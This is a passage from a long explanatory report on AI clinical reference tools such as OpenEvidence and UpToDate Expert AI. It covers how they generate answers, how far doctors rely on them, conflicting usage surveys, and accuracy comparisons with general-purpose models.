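# AI clinical reference tools: aid to or substitute for physician judgement, and the evidence in paediatrics

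## What are AI clinical reference tools, and when do they replace judgement?

AI clinical reference tools are products that answer health professionals' clinical questions and cite medical sources. A doctor types a question in ordinary language, such as how often to repeat a test, and seconds later reads a short written answer with links to guidelines and journal articles. The best known is OpenEvidence, a free American service, and the publishers of older medical references have since released their own tools. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can also answer medical questions, but their makers did not build them for medicine.

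The makers present these tools as aids to a doctor who stays responsible for the patient. Whether a tool works as an aid in a given case depends on how it produces its answer and what the doctor does with that answer.

### What doctors used before

Doctors who wanted evidence used to search PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical papers, or open a reference work. PubMed returns a list of papers, and doctors have to choose which ones to read, then reconcile their findings. The number of papers keeps growing. Contrary Research, an investment firm's publication, puts the rate at two new papers a minute as of 2016.

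Reference works save doctors most of that work, because physicians have done the reading in advance. UpToDate, which began in 1992 and has belonged to Wolters Kluwer since 2008, consists of peer-reviewed narrative articles by experts. DynaMed, which began in 1995 and now belongs to EBSCO, covers similar topics in bulleted summaries, with grades for the strength of the evidence. Both are sold by subscription. Doctors look up a topic in either one and read until they find the relevant paragraph.

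The new tools remove that final reading step. The librarians Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) note in *OpenEvidence*, their review of the product, that a single question can describe a whole case, including several conditions and treatments. Paul Sax, an infectious disease specialist in Boston, finds this way of searching much more flexible than the older systems, according to the news site Infobae's retelling of an NBC News report on OpenEvidence.

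In exchange, doctors lose some of the checks on what they read. The librarian who writes the UBC Wiki page on OpenEvidence distinguishes searching for sources from searching for answers, and objects that language models give the answer but hide the search. An UpToDate article has named authors who disclose their interests, and every subscriber reads the same text, so thousands of people could notice a mistake. A generated answer has no author, and often only one person reads it. EBSCO, which now offers a generative feature called Dyna AI, states in its *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* that licensed medical professionals have reviewed the information on its sites. It exempts the output that the software generates for the user, which leaves the doctor to review it.

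### The main products and who pays for them

OpenEvidence is free and unlimited for health professionals and students in the United States and Canada who register with proof of their occupation. Anyone else gets a limited version with a weekly cap. By April 2026 the company had signed licences with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. It changes the product often. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported three new models in September 2026, also free to US clinicians.

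Advertisers fund OpenEvidence. In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises that advertisers can never influence an answer, and that answers and advertisements come from "fully unconnected systems". We have only the company's word for that separation. Advertisements can still appear beside an answer. Contrary Research gives the example of a doctor who asks about diabetes treatments and may see a drug manufacturer's sponsored summary on the page. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish report that draws on the *Financial Times*, puts the company's expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million. Hospitals can build OpenEvidence into their patient records, and Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes that version as free too. The company left the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, citing the EU's AI Act, according to Avvenire's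 *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence, l’app usata dai due terzi dei medici* (2026).

Wolters Kluwer sells its tool, UpToDate Expert AI, to hospitals. Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced it in September 2025, at first for selected customers of UpToDate's Enterprise Edition. The tool answers only from Wolters Kluwer's own content, and doctors can view the assumptions, source and reasoning steps behind an answer. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reports that the UpToDate Pro Plus plan extends the tool to students, residents and group practices. Martyniuk and McNeil put the price of UpToDate itself at $579 a year.

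Elsevier, the journal publisher, developed ClinicalKey AI with OpenEvidence (*Elsevier Health launches ClinicalKey, an AI-powered clinical decision support tool for clinicians*, 2024). The tool draws on Elsevier's textbooks and journals, society guidelines and some journals from other publishers. Health organisations buy it through sales representatives, and medical students in the United States and Canada can use it free for a year, according to the product page *Meet the all-new ClinicalKey AI, with expanded full-text content and upgraded features*.

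Subscriptions also fund AMBOSS. The company introduced its AI Mode in November 2025 and restricts it to its own library, US guidelines and a drug database (AMBOSS, 2025). Plans for practising clinicians include AI Mode and start at $21.50 a month. In *A new standard for clinical practice*, the company says it is independent of industry sponsorship.

Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, launched its assistant in 2023, and doctors used it mostly for insurance letters and patient leaflets. Two years later Doximity moved into clinical reference by buying Pathway, a six-person firm with a database of guidelines, drugs and trials, and building that material into the assistant. The assistant is now called Ask, was formerly called DoxGPT (Phull, 2026, *Introducing the Doximity Clinical AI Suite*), and is free for doctors. Doximity reports that more than 11,000 physicians evaluate and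 improve its answers. This may well raise their general quality, but doctors who ask a new question get an answer within seconds, before any of those physicians can read it.

### How a tool produces an answer

Most of these products use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. Elsevier, for example, keeps its medical content in a database, and its software retrieves passages for each question. Rhett Alden, chief technology officer of Elsevier Health Markets, told TechTarget that clinicians mistakenly believe the company trained a language model on that content.

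For example, Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence for "cervical screening guidelines for female patients between the age of 18-30".

The software first interprets the query. ClinicalKey AI, for instance, expands the doctor's wording before it searches, according to CHAI's *ClinicalKey AI*, Elsevier's entry in a registry that the Coalition for Health AI keeps. If the doctor leaves out a relevant detail, the answer can be wrong for the patient. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, another library review, warn that accuracy depends on how clear and specific the input is. The screening question doesn't include a country, and OpenEvidence's default answers are often meant for practitioners in the United States, so a doctor in Toronto has to add that she works in Canada. The question also doesn't include whether the patient has a weakened immune system, which can change the schedule.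 ClinicalKey AI could not supply that detail because it has no access to patient records.

ClinicalKey AI then runs a vector search. Broadly, this kind of search converts the question and every stored passage into long lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage about Pap tests in young women can therefore match even if it shares hardly any words with the query. But a passage with a similar meaning may not fit the patient, because advice on following up an abnormal result reads much like advice on routine screening. The search also cannot return material that is not in the database, and Elsevier cautions that answers may miss recent literature it has not yet indexed.

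A search usually finds more sources than an answer can use, so the software has to choose among them. ClinicalKey AI picks references mainly for relevance and, where it can, gives priority to practice guidelines, meta-analyses, Cochrane reviews and large randomised trials. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that rates sources by GRADE, an established framework for judging the quality of medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The typical selection error is to rely on a small study where a guideline should be used. Infobae reports that doctors who spoke to NBC News had seen poorly founded conclusions in unusual cases and answers that relied on small samples, though they had also noticed improvement.

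Martyniuk and McNeil's test gives some idea of how much the selection of references can change. They ran the same question from the same account in DeepConsult, OpenEvidence's long-report mode, on 15 April and 13 May 2026. The April report had 13 references and the May report had 23, so two colleagues who asked a month apart would have had different evidence in front of them. New publications cannot explain the whole difference, since the May list also went back a year further, to 2017. UpToDate's article on the subject had 74 references, the oldest from 1984. American sources made up 12 of the 13 references in the April report, 19 of the 23 in the May report and 50 of the 74 in UpToDate. One question run twice is weak evidence of how often the selection changes, and a longer list does not necessarily make a better answer.

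A language model then writes the answer from the selected passages. AMBOSS warns users that AI Mode may misinterpret information, overlook relevant details or return incomplete results, particularly on new, rare or poorly studied topics. These faults can cause two kinds of error. An error of commission recommends an action that is wrong for the patient, such as a screening test for an 18-year-old whom the guideline excludes. An error of omission leaves out an action the patient needs, such as the closer follow-up that someone with a weakened immune system may need. Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence in the answer can still be true.

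Last, the software attaches citations. Elsevier claims that ClinicalKey AI checks each assertion in an answer against the references it cites. Without a reliable check, a citation can link to a real paper that does not support the sentence it follows, and only independent tests can establish how often that happens.

Mistakes made at an early step tend to be hard to see later. If the Toronto doctor never mentioned Canada, the tool can search, select and write as designed, and cite every source correctly, but still follow the wrong country's guideline.

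### Supervised aid and substitute

A tool is a supervised aid when the doctor forms a judgement, checks the tool's answer and can reject it. It is a substitute when its answer settles the decision without the doctor independently checking it. Both definitions depend on how the doctor uses the tool, whichever product it is. A doctor can use a general-purpose model as a supervised aid, and a doctor who copies a treatment from UpToDate without thinking it through has used a traditional, expert-reviewed reference as a substitute.

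Suppose a 24-year-old woman with a weakened immune system asks her doctor whether she needs cervical screening. The doctor can use the tool to four different degrees.

A physician may use the tool only to look up a fact. For example, she knows that her patient needs screening and which guideline applies, but she has forgotten the interval between tests. The tool supplies the interval, which she can quickly check against the linked guideline. If she copies it without checking, even this look-up is unsupervised, and the tool alone has determined a small part of the decision.

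She may instead use the tool to check a plan she has already made. She has decided to test today and again in a year, and asks whether current guidelines support that. AMBOSS recommends this kind of use when it suggests AI Mode for a quick second opinion. Because she decided first, she can see any disagreement and has a reason to look again. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. She might drop a sound plan because the tool's answer differs from it.

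Or she has no plan of her own, so she asks the tool what screening this patient needs, then verifies the answer by opening the cited guideline and checking that it covers women of this age with this condition. Wolters Kluwer describes much the same sequence for UpToDate Expert AI, in which clinicians review the recommendation and then decide. Reading a cited passage can confirm or refute the claims in the answer, so it catches many errors of commission. It is much worse at catching omissions, because to notice one she needs some idea of what a complete answer would contain, and she may have asked the tool because she had none.

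Finally, she may ask for a plan and act on it. She asks the same question and gets the same answer as before, but orders the test without opening the source or weighing the advice against what she knows of the patient. This is substitution even if the answer happens to be right and the patient comes to no harm, because nobody was in a position to catch an error.

### What the makers say about intended use

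In its terms of use, OpenEvidence (2025) offers the service "for educational and informational purposes only" and says it should not "substitute for the clinical judgment of a qualified healthcare professional". Doctors who accept the terms agree that they alone are responsible for evaluating the information and for how they use it. They also agree not to take the content as a sign that a treatment is safe or effective for a specific individual, although this is close to what a doctor treating a patient wants to know. Another clause restricts readers to using the content as their own health care provider prescribes, which is an odd condition to set for doctors. The terms seem written more to limit the company's liability than to describe how doctors work. They date from May 2025. OpenEvidence revised them that December, and the legal notice that NBC News consulted in 2026 has the same substance.

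Other makers take a similar position. Elsevier instructs doctors to verify every ClinicalKey AI response against primary sources and rules out its use as a standalone tool for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Medscape, which also has an AI tool on its medical news site, tells doctors that final decisions should always rest on their professional judgement. AMBOSS is more practical than most and advises against using AI Mode in urgent situations where the doctor would have no time to review the information independently. Supervision depends on the chance to do that review, and this chance also matters in US law on decision-support software.

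The makers market these tools as help with the decision itself. Doximity promises "confident medication decisions". Martyniuk and McNeil note that OpenEvidence has described its product as a copilot for "high-stakes decisions at the point of care". In its App Store listing, OpenEvidence also quotes the late psychologist Daniel Kahneman praising a "shift from judgment to calculation". The disclaimer is therefore only one of several messages doctors receive about how to use the tools, though this doesn't prove that they rely on them too much.

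A disclaimer is poor evidence of how doctors use a tool, because it makes them responsible whether or not they read the guideline. Checking takes time, but the makers advertise these tools largely for their speed. Hospitals do not always know how the tools are used, because many doctors use them on their own devices, as Girish Nadkarni, head of AI at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, acknowledged to NBC News.

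TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a study in *JAMA* in which about half of physicians' OpenEvidence queries concerned clinical decisions, often outside their own specialty, where their prior judgement is likely to be the weakest check on the answer. A record of a treatment query doesn't show whether the doctor then compared the answer with a guideline or wrote the prescription at once. Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*, describes a night shift at Mount Sinai when two medical students and a resident were consulting OpenEvidence within seconds of a patient arriving with puzzling symptoms. They are unlikely to have settled on their own plan by then, so whether they supervised the tool depends on what they did after reading the answer.

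## How many doctors use them, and for what?

OpenEvidence claims that about two-thirds of American physicians use its product. The company's usage records suggest a lower share, perhaps four in ten in a given month. Estimates from surveys that also cover other tools range from about a third of doctors to more than nine in ten, mostly because the surveys' sponsors asked different questions.

### OpenEvidence's figures

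In spring 2026 the company told NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians, or 65% of the total, had used the service in April, in almost 27 million "clinical encounters". These figures imply a total of about one million US physicians, and an average of about 42 encounters per user for the month, or two every working day. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026) and the Indian newspaper Mint both repeat the NBC report and attribute its numbers to the company.

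The 27 million "encounters" OpenEvidence reported for April were almost certainly questions typed into the software, although in medicine an encounter is normally a patient's visit. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) treated them as visits, describing doctors querying the service during 27 million encounters. The *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's records, published on 15 October 2026, found 703,265 active users in June, averaging 39.5 queries each. That makes 27.8 million queries in the month, very close to the April figure. A doctor who asks three questions about one patient would therefore count three times, as would a resident who asks three questions while revising for an exam.

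OpenEvidence also calls these questions consultations. In March 2026 it recorded a million of them in a day for the first time, and its founder, Daniel Nadler, described them in the company's announcement (OpenEvidence, 2026) as "one million moments where a patient received better, faster, and more informed care". The company had counted questions but had not measured the care patients received.

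The figure for September was more than 42 million questions, about 50% more than in June. Exame notes that these were not necessarily about different patients. Use may have grown that fast over the summer, or the company may count questions that the researchers left out, such as those from other countries.

The company's figure for physicians is harder to accept. OpenEvidence claimed 650,000 for April alone. Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that 556,200 physicians used it at least once in the researchers' records, which run from January 2024 to June 2026. The most likely explanation is that the company counted other professionals as physicians. Its funding announcement of January 2026 credits December's 18 million consultations to "verified physicians" in one place and to doctors and other healthcare professionals in another. In the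 *JAMA* data, physicians were 58% of all users. If they were also 58% of the users active in June, about 411,000 physicians used the service that month, or roughly 41% of a million. This is only an estimate, because the mix of professions may have changed over time.

OpenEvidence's claims about daily use look even weaker. In March it announced that a majority of practising US physicians used the service every day. Based on the company's implied total of a million practising physicians, that would be more than 500,000 people, or nine in ten of the physicians who had ever tried it by June. Yet the average physician user sent 37.1 queries a month, barely more than one a day. Some doctors send far more, so many others must go days without sending any.

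Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites April's 65% alongside a Bloomberg report from seven months earlier that the company had signed up half of American doctors. The two figures can't be used to calculate growth, because sign-ups are a different measure and count doctors who may never have returned. The *JAMA* records are better for tracking growth. They start with 355 active users in January 2024, and the share of users who came back the following month rose from about 70% that year to 90% in 2026, according to TechTarget.

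The study isn't fully independent. OpenEvidence supplied the data, without names, and employs three of the co-authors, though it did not fund the work. *JAMA*'s publisher also licenses its journals to the company. Still, the study's count of physicians is well below the one OpenEvidence advertises, which is some reason to trust the study's count.

Hospitals have not always had their own figures on how many of their doctors use these tools. Executives at Mount Sinai in New York learned at a meeting with OpenEvidence's leaders that a third of the system's 9,000 doctors regularly used the company's tool, according to the Miami Herald.

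### Why the surveys disagree

Four organisations, all with some stake in the subject, published surveys of doctors in 2026. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Pennic (2026) reports Doximity's results in *Doximity Releases 2026 Report on Physician AI Adoption Across 15 Medical Specialties*. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, published *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, and a market research firm reported a survey from seven countries in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*.

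| Survey | Respondents | Question | Results | Sponsor's or publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 1,342 US physicians, January to February 2026 | Which of 17 uses of AI do you currently incorporate into your practice? | 39% summaries of research and standards of care; 17% assistive diagnosis | Speaks for physicians; its journals have a content agreement with OpenEvidence |
| Doximity, in Pennic | 3,151 physicians in 15 specialties | Whether they use AI, and for what (exact wording not in Pennic) | 63% use AI; 35% literature search; 29% voice-based notes | Offers an assistant that competes with OpenEvidence |
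| Wolters Kluwer | Doctors and nurses, with no sample size | How frequently do you use GenAI at work? | 74% of doctors at least weekly; 54% summarise literature or analyse data | Sells UpToDate Expert AI |
| EMARKETER | 1,165 physicians in seven countries, March 2026 | Whether they use generative AI in practice, and which tools (exact wording not in EMARKETER) | 92% use it; ChatGPT 83%, Gemini 50%, OpenEvidence 36%, UpToDate's AI search 32% | Advises drug companies on how to reach doctors |

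Much of the spread arises because some surveys asked about a single task and others about AI use more broadly. The AMA's 39% covers one task, reading AI summaries of research and standards of care, which is close to what AI clinical reference tools do. EMARKETER's 92% covers generative AI for any clinical purpose. Wolters Kluwer asked about any use at work, so its 74% includes doctors who only use AI to draft their notes.

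The AMA's 39% is up from 13% in 2024. It is close to the rough estimate that 41% of physicians used OpenEvidence in June, but the two figures measure different things. The AMA's figure includes research summaries from any AI product and comes from months earlier. Its survey question may also miss some users, since a doctor who looks up a dose on her own phone may not think she has incorporated AI into her practice. Jonathan Chen, who has worked on AI in medicine for a decade, told Science Friday he bets many doctors use AI without realising it, and gave Google search as an example.

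Headline figures can mislead even when the survey is sound. The AMA's summary says that over 80% of physicians currently use AI professionally, but only 72% reported using it, by picking at least one use from the survey's list. The 81% total also includes the 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offers. Pennic describes Doximity's 63% as daily use in one place and as the share who actively use AI in another. The second reading is more plausible, because even in neurology, the specialty with the highest adoption, only 64% used AI at all.

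EMARKETER's 36% for OpenEvidence may be lower than the company's 65% partly because the survey's respondents came from the US, Canada, the UK, China, Germany, France and Italy. OpenEvidence withdrew from four of these countries, the UK and the three in the EU, during 2026. EMARKETER doesn't break the result down by country. As an illustration, if half the respondents were American and nobody else used the product, 36% overall would mean that 72% of the Americans used it.

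In January OpenEvidence claimed to have more American physician users than all other AI tools for physicians combined, a comparison that excludes general-purpose models. By March it claimed more than "all other AIs in the world—combined". But the EMARKETER survey found more than twice as many doctors using ChatGPT as OpenEvidence across its seven countries, though the ChatGPT figure may include a version for clinicians as well as the public one. The four products' shares add up to 201%, so the average respondent used about two of them. American doctors may well prefer OpenEvidence when they have a free choice. By OpenEvidence's own account (2026), they did in a randomised study called NOHARM, where it had 22.3% of responses against 19.8% for all other outside chatbots.

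None of the sponsors gains from a finding that doctors have little use for AI. Their numbers may still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to the AMA's survey, because the AMA publishes the survey's question, sample and limits. Even in that survey, participation was voluntary, and doctors interested in AI were probably more willing to answer.

### What doctors ask

The doctors who spoke to NBC News described asking ordinary questions. One wanted to know whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medication. Another used OpenEvidence to confirm that a spinal fracture needed a CT scan and not an X-ray. Mint reported that doctors also used it to review treatment options, double-check diagnoses, write discharge notes and prepare for licensing exams.

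In the *JAMA* study, researchers classified 38.8 million queries and put 51.9% of physicians' questions and 55% of nurse practitioners' under clinical decision-making. The corresponding author, Anupam Jena, a physician and health policy professor at Harvard, told NBC News that about 60% of searches on OpenEvidence concern clinical decisions, meaning treatments or diagnoses for a particular patient. The published figure for physicians is the better one to use, since the study is probably the finished form of the work behind his remark.

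Physicians asked most often about treatment and management, which made up 33.1% of their queries, compared with 13.9% for diagnosis. The treatment questions included which drug to choose, how to adjust a dose, whether a drug was safe and what to do about complications. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order in 620 real OpenEvidence questions, with treatment and toxicity first, then evaluation and management, then diagnosis and prognosis. This is weaker support than an independent study would give, because Jena and the *JAMA* study's first author also worked on it and the questions came from the same company.

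An analysis of another product suggests the opposite. In KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026), the physician executive Neha Pathak describes a sample from millions of AI sessions on an unnamed medical reference tool. About 40% of the searches were for information about diagnoses and 18% were for overviews of conditions, while treatment and dosing searches were less common. Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't define the categories, which probably explain part of the difference. "Information about diagnoses" could include any question about a disease the patient is already known to have. The potassium question could be classed as diagnosis, because the doctor wanted to know the cause, or as drug safety.

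Trainees may use these tools more for diagnosis. CNN reports that many medical students and residents, and some doctors who have finished training, use chatbots to help build a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Its reporters interviewed eight doctors and trainees, all regular users, so their accounts illustrate the practice but don't show how common it is.

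Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. Physicians who had graduated within the past decade sent 61.8% of physicians' queries. Oncologists and haematologists used the service most, followed by internists and family doctors, while ophthalmologists, radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons used it less.

Doctors also asked many questions outside their own specialty, ranging from 35% of queries among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Emergency physicians treat heart attacks, fractures and poisonings on the same shift, so a system that sorts questions by specialty will assign most of their normal work to other specialties. The 70% for surgeons is better evidence that doctors ask about unfamiliar fields, though surgeons also need to ask about their patients' other conditions,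 such as diabetes. In their own fields, doctors mostly searched for studies and guidelines, while outside them they asked for basic information on diseases and drugs.

### Residents and paediatricians

Residents (doctors still in specialist training) and fellows together sent 27.2% of physicians' queries. *Resident resource use in clinical settings* (Aronoff and Mueller, 2026) gives some idea of what else residents use. In June 2025, the two librarians asked residents at the University at Buffalo to name, without a list to choose from, the resources they used daily or weekly to answer clinical questions. Of the 39 who replied, 35 named UpToDate, 23 OpenEvidence, 17 the medical calculator MDCalc and three ChatGPT.

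OpenEvidence had reached 59% of these residents but had not replaced UpToDate, which 90% still used. One resident explained that UpToDate is good when the diagnosis is fairly certain but loses its helpfulness when it isn't. A tool that can take in a whole case might fill that gap. Of the residents, 92% heard about new resources from other residents and only 10% from librarians, so a tool can spread through a hospital well before anyone there has assessed it.

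The survey went to about 445 residents, and only 39 answered, fewer than one in eleven. Even if those 39 had been a random sample, the true share for OpenEvidence could be anywhere from about 43% to 73%. People who reply to a survey about information tools may also be unusually interested in them. The results were more than a year old when they appeared in October 2026.

There is no good figure for how many paediatricians use these tools. Six of the Buffalo residents were in paediatrics, far too few to draw conclusions about the specialty. Paediatricians made up about a tenth of the AMA's respondents, but the AMA did not publish their answers separately. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 67,000 members, has agreed to supply OpenEvidence with its policies, its journals and the *Red Book*, its reference on childhood infections. The announcement shows that both organisations expect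 paediatricians to use the service, but it includes no figure for how many do.

Use varies so much between specialties that the average for all physicians is not a reliable estimate of use in paediatrics. A survey of paediatricians would also miss many questions about children, because family doctors and emergency physicians treat children too, and may need the help more than paediatricians do. A better measure would be the share of all queries that concern a child.

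### How far usage figures can measure reliance

Usage records are good evidence of habit. Nine in ten users return the next month, so most evidently find the tool worth using. The records also allow a rough estimate of how much of a doctor's work involves the tool. Physicians in the AMA survey spent a median of 35 hours a week on direct patient care, or about 150 hours a month. At 37.1 queries a month, the average physician on OpenEvidence asks about one question for every four hours with patients. The survey and the usage records cover different groups of doctors, and some doctors use the tool much more than average, but doctors still seem to make most clinical decisions without a query.

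Query totals don't measure how doctors use the answers. Kassel Galaty, an emergency physician, told NBC News that she usually clicks through to the papers an answer cites, but the company's total counts her queries the same way as everyone else's. The doctor who asked about the spinal fracture seems to have been checking an existing plan, but a doctor with no plan could have typed the same question, "CT or X-ray for suspected spinal fracture?"

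In EMARKETER's survey, 12% of physicians said AI influences their clinical decisions significantly and 61% said it does so to some degree. These figures come closer to measuring reliance than any count of queries does, but they don't separate helpful influence, such as dropping a bad plan after reading a guideline, from harmful influence, such as dropping a good plan because a chatbot disagreed. Doctors may also misjudge how much an answer has swayed them.

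Nadler treats use as a sign of trust. When critics cite tests in which general-purpose models did better, he replies that there is no contest over which tool doctors use and trust. Avvenire objects that this makes popularity its own proof. Doctors may keep using a tool because it is free, fast and already on their phones. Some may trust it so little that they check every answer, yet they would add as many queries to the total as doctors who don't. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a doctor would have done without the answer and what she did after reading it.

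## How accurate are their answers?

OpenEvidence usually answers correctly when a clear guideline covers the question, but is less reliable when the case is complicated. Researchers disagree on whether it and similar clinical tools are more accurate than general-purpose models. Of three large comparisons from 2026, one favoured the general-purpose models and two favoured the clinical tools. The results probably differ mostly because the researchers ran their tests at different times and with different methods, so none of the three reliably shows which product is more accurate now.

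### Early studies of OpenEvidence

The preprint *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviewed four databases up to January 2026 and found only eleven peer-reviewed evaluations of OpenEvidence, three of which included it just for comparison with other systems. It calls this thin evidence for a product that so many doctors use. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models between January 2022 and September 2025.

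In the eleven studies, OpenEvidence did best on structured questions covered by a guideline. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted a source that it had cited correctly. It often confirmed what doctors had already decided, which is reassuring if they were right but makes it hard to tell what the tool added. Some early studies were also very small. Avvenire mentions one in which the Mayo Clinic, an investor in OpenEvidence, praised the tool's accuracy on the basis of five cases.

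OpenEvidence does well on tests like the one in *Battle of the Bots* (Borgonovo, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025), which used 126 multiple-choice questions on bone and joint infections, written only from the strongest recommendations in published guidelines. In April 2025 OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot each got 119 right, or 94.4%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 117. A two-question difference could easily be chance, and Copilot is a general office assistant, so the result is no evidence that a medical tool had an advantage over the best general-purpose ones. OpenEvidence missed a question about who is at risk of infection after a fracture. The correct answer under the guideline was smokers, a recommendation with unanimous expert support but only weak studies behind it. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right, and most of the other systems chose better-known risks such as diabetes.

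Open-ended answers have no answer key, so people have to judge their accuracy. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries looked up ten common conditions in OpenEvidence and rated about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. The score for comprehensiveness was 73%. The clinicians were also the study's authors and knew which tool they were rating, so both figures may be too high.

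High average scores can also hide a rare dangerous answer. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), from the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, describes a study of medication errors OpenEvidence can make, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. Doctors may feel safest using the tool for medication questions. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in a medical journal, quotes Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI. Rodman uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups "like a drug dose" and a general-purpose model for tricky cases.

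### The *Nature Medicine* study

General-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI in a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health, had released an early version in 2025 as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The published version tested newer general-purpose models, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores.

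The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 health questions from HealthBench, each with a list of points a good answer should make.

| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
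| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The MedQA scores are close. Claude answered 451 of the 500 questions correctly and OpenEvidence 448. The gap is much wider on HealthBench, where both clinical tools scored more than 14 points below the weakest general-purpose model.

The third test used 100 real questions that physicians had asked a language model. Twelve clinicians rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. The general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools, both on average and on most individual questions. The clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

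Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that ratings like these favour general-purpose models because they write more fluently. iatroX, a competitor of OpenEvidence, wrote in its blog post *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* that OpenEvidence was particularly weak on clarity in this test. An unclear answer can mislead a hurried doctor, but a low clarity rating doesn't mean the recommendation was wrong. Ghassemi and Rodman still found the use of real questions the most convincing part of the study. The researchers called the clinical tools "likely safe for routine use" and denied only that they were superior.

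OpenEvidence responded by publicly accusing the researchers of bias and bad methods, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. It also wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology.

Its best scientific objection is that a model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The journal's peer reviewers had raised the same problem, and the preprint acknowledged it. Contamination is a good reason to discount the MedQA and HealthBench scores. But the researchers added the 100 real questions in response to the reviewers, and the general-purpose models did better on those too, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole result.

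The company also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required, but declined to say more. The preprint lists his consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini, and his shares in three companies. The researchers also recommend that hospitals develop their own models, so they may well have had an interest in the outcome. That interest would have had little influence on the twelve clinicians' ratings, because they couldn't see which system they were rating.

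UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce the test, and that the researchers had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The researchers published their scoring instructions and some sample questions, but not all 100, so outsiders can't check whether the full set was fair.

### The 149-physician study

Within weeks, Feng and colleagues reported the opposite result. They asked 149 physicians in 36 states to compare how OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 620 OpenEvidence questions. Each physician saw a question from their own specialty with two unlabelled answers. They judged accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness separately, choosing the better answer or calling it a tie.

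The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities.

OpenEvidence led consistently, but that doesn't mean the other systems were usually wrong. Physicians judged it more accurate than Claude in 38.1% of their direct comparisons, and in the rest they saw no difference or preferred Claude. Counting only answers that physicians called "much better" reduced OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy to 9.6 points.

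Answer length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and 2.1 when its answer was longer, so GPT-5.5 may have come last largely because its answers were short. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter.

OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. However, none of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. Selection bias is a bigger worry, because only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the survey. Familiarity with OpenEvidence's style could also have raised its ratings, since its lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with an account and 22.6 among those without one. The lead among those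 without an account is still large, so familiarity explains only part of the preference.

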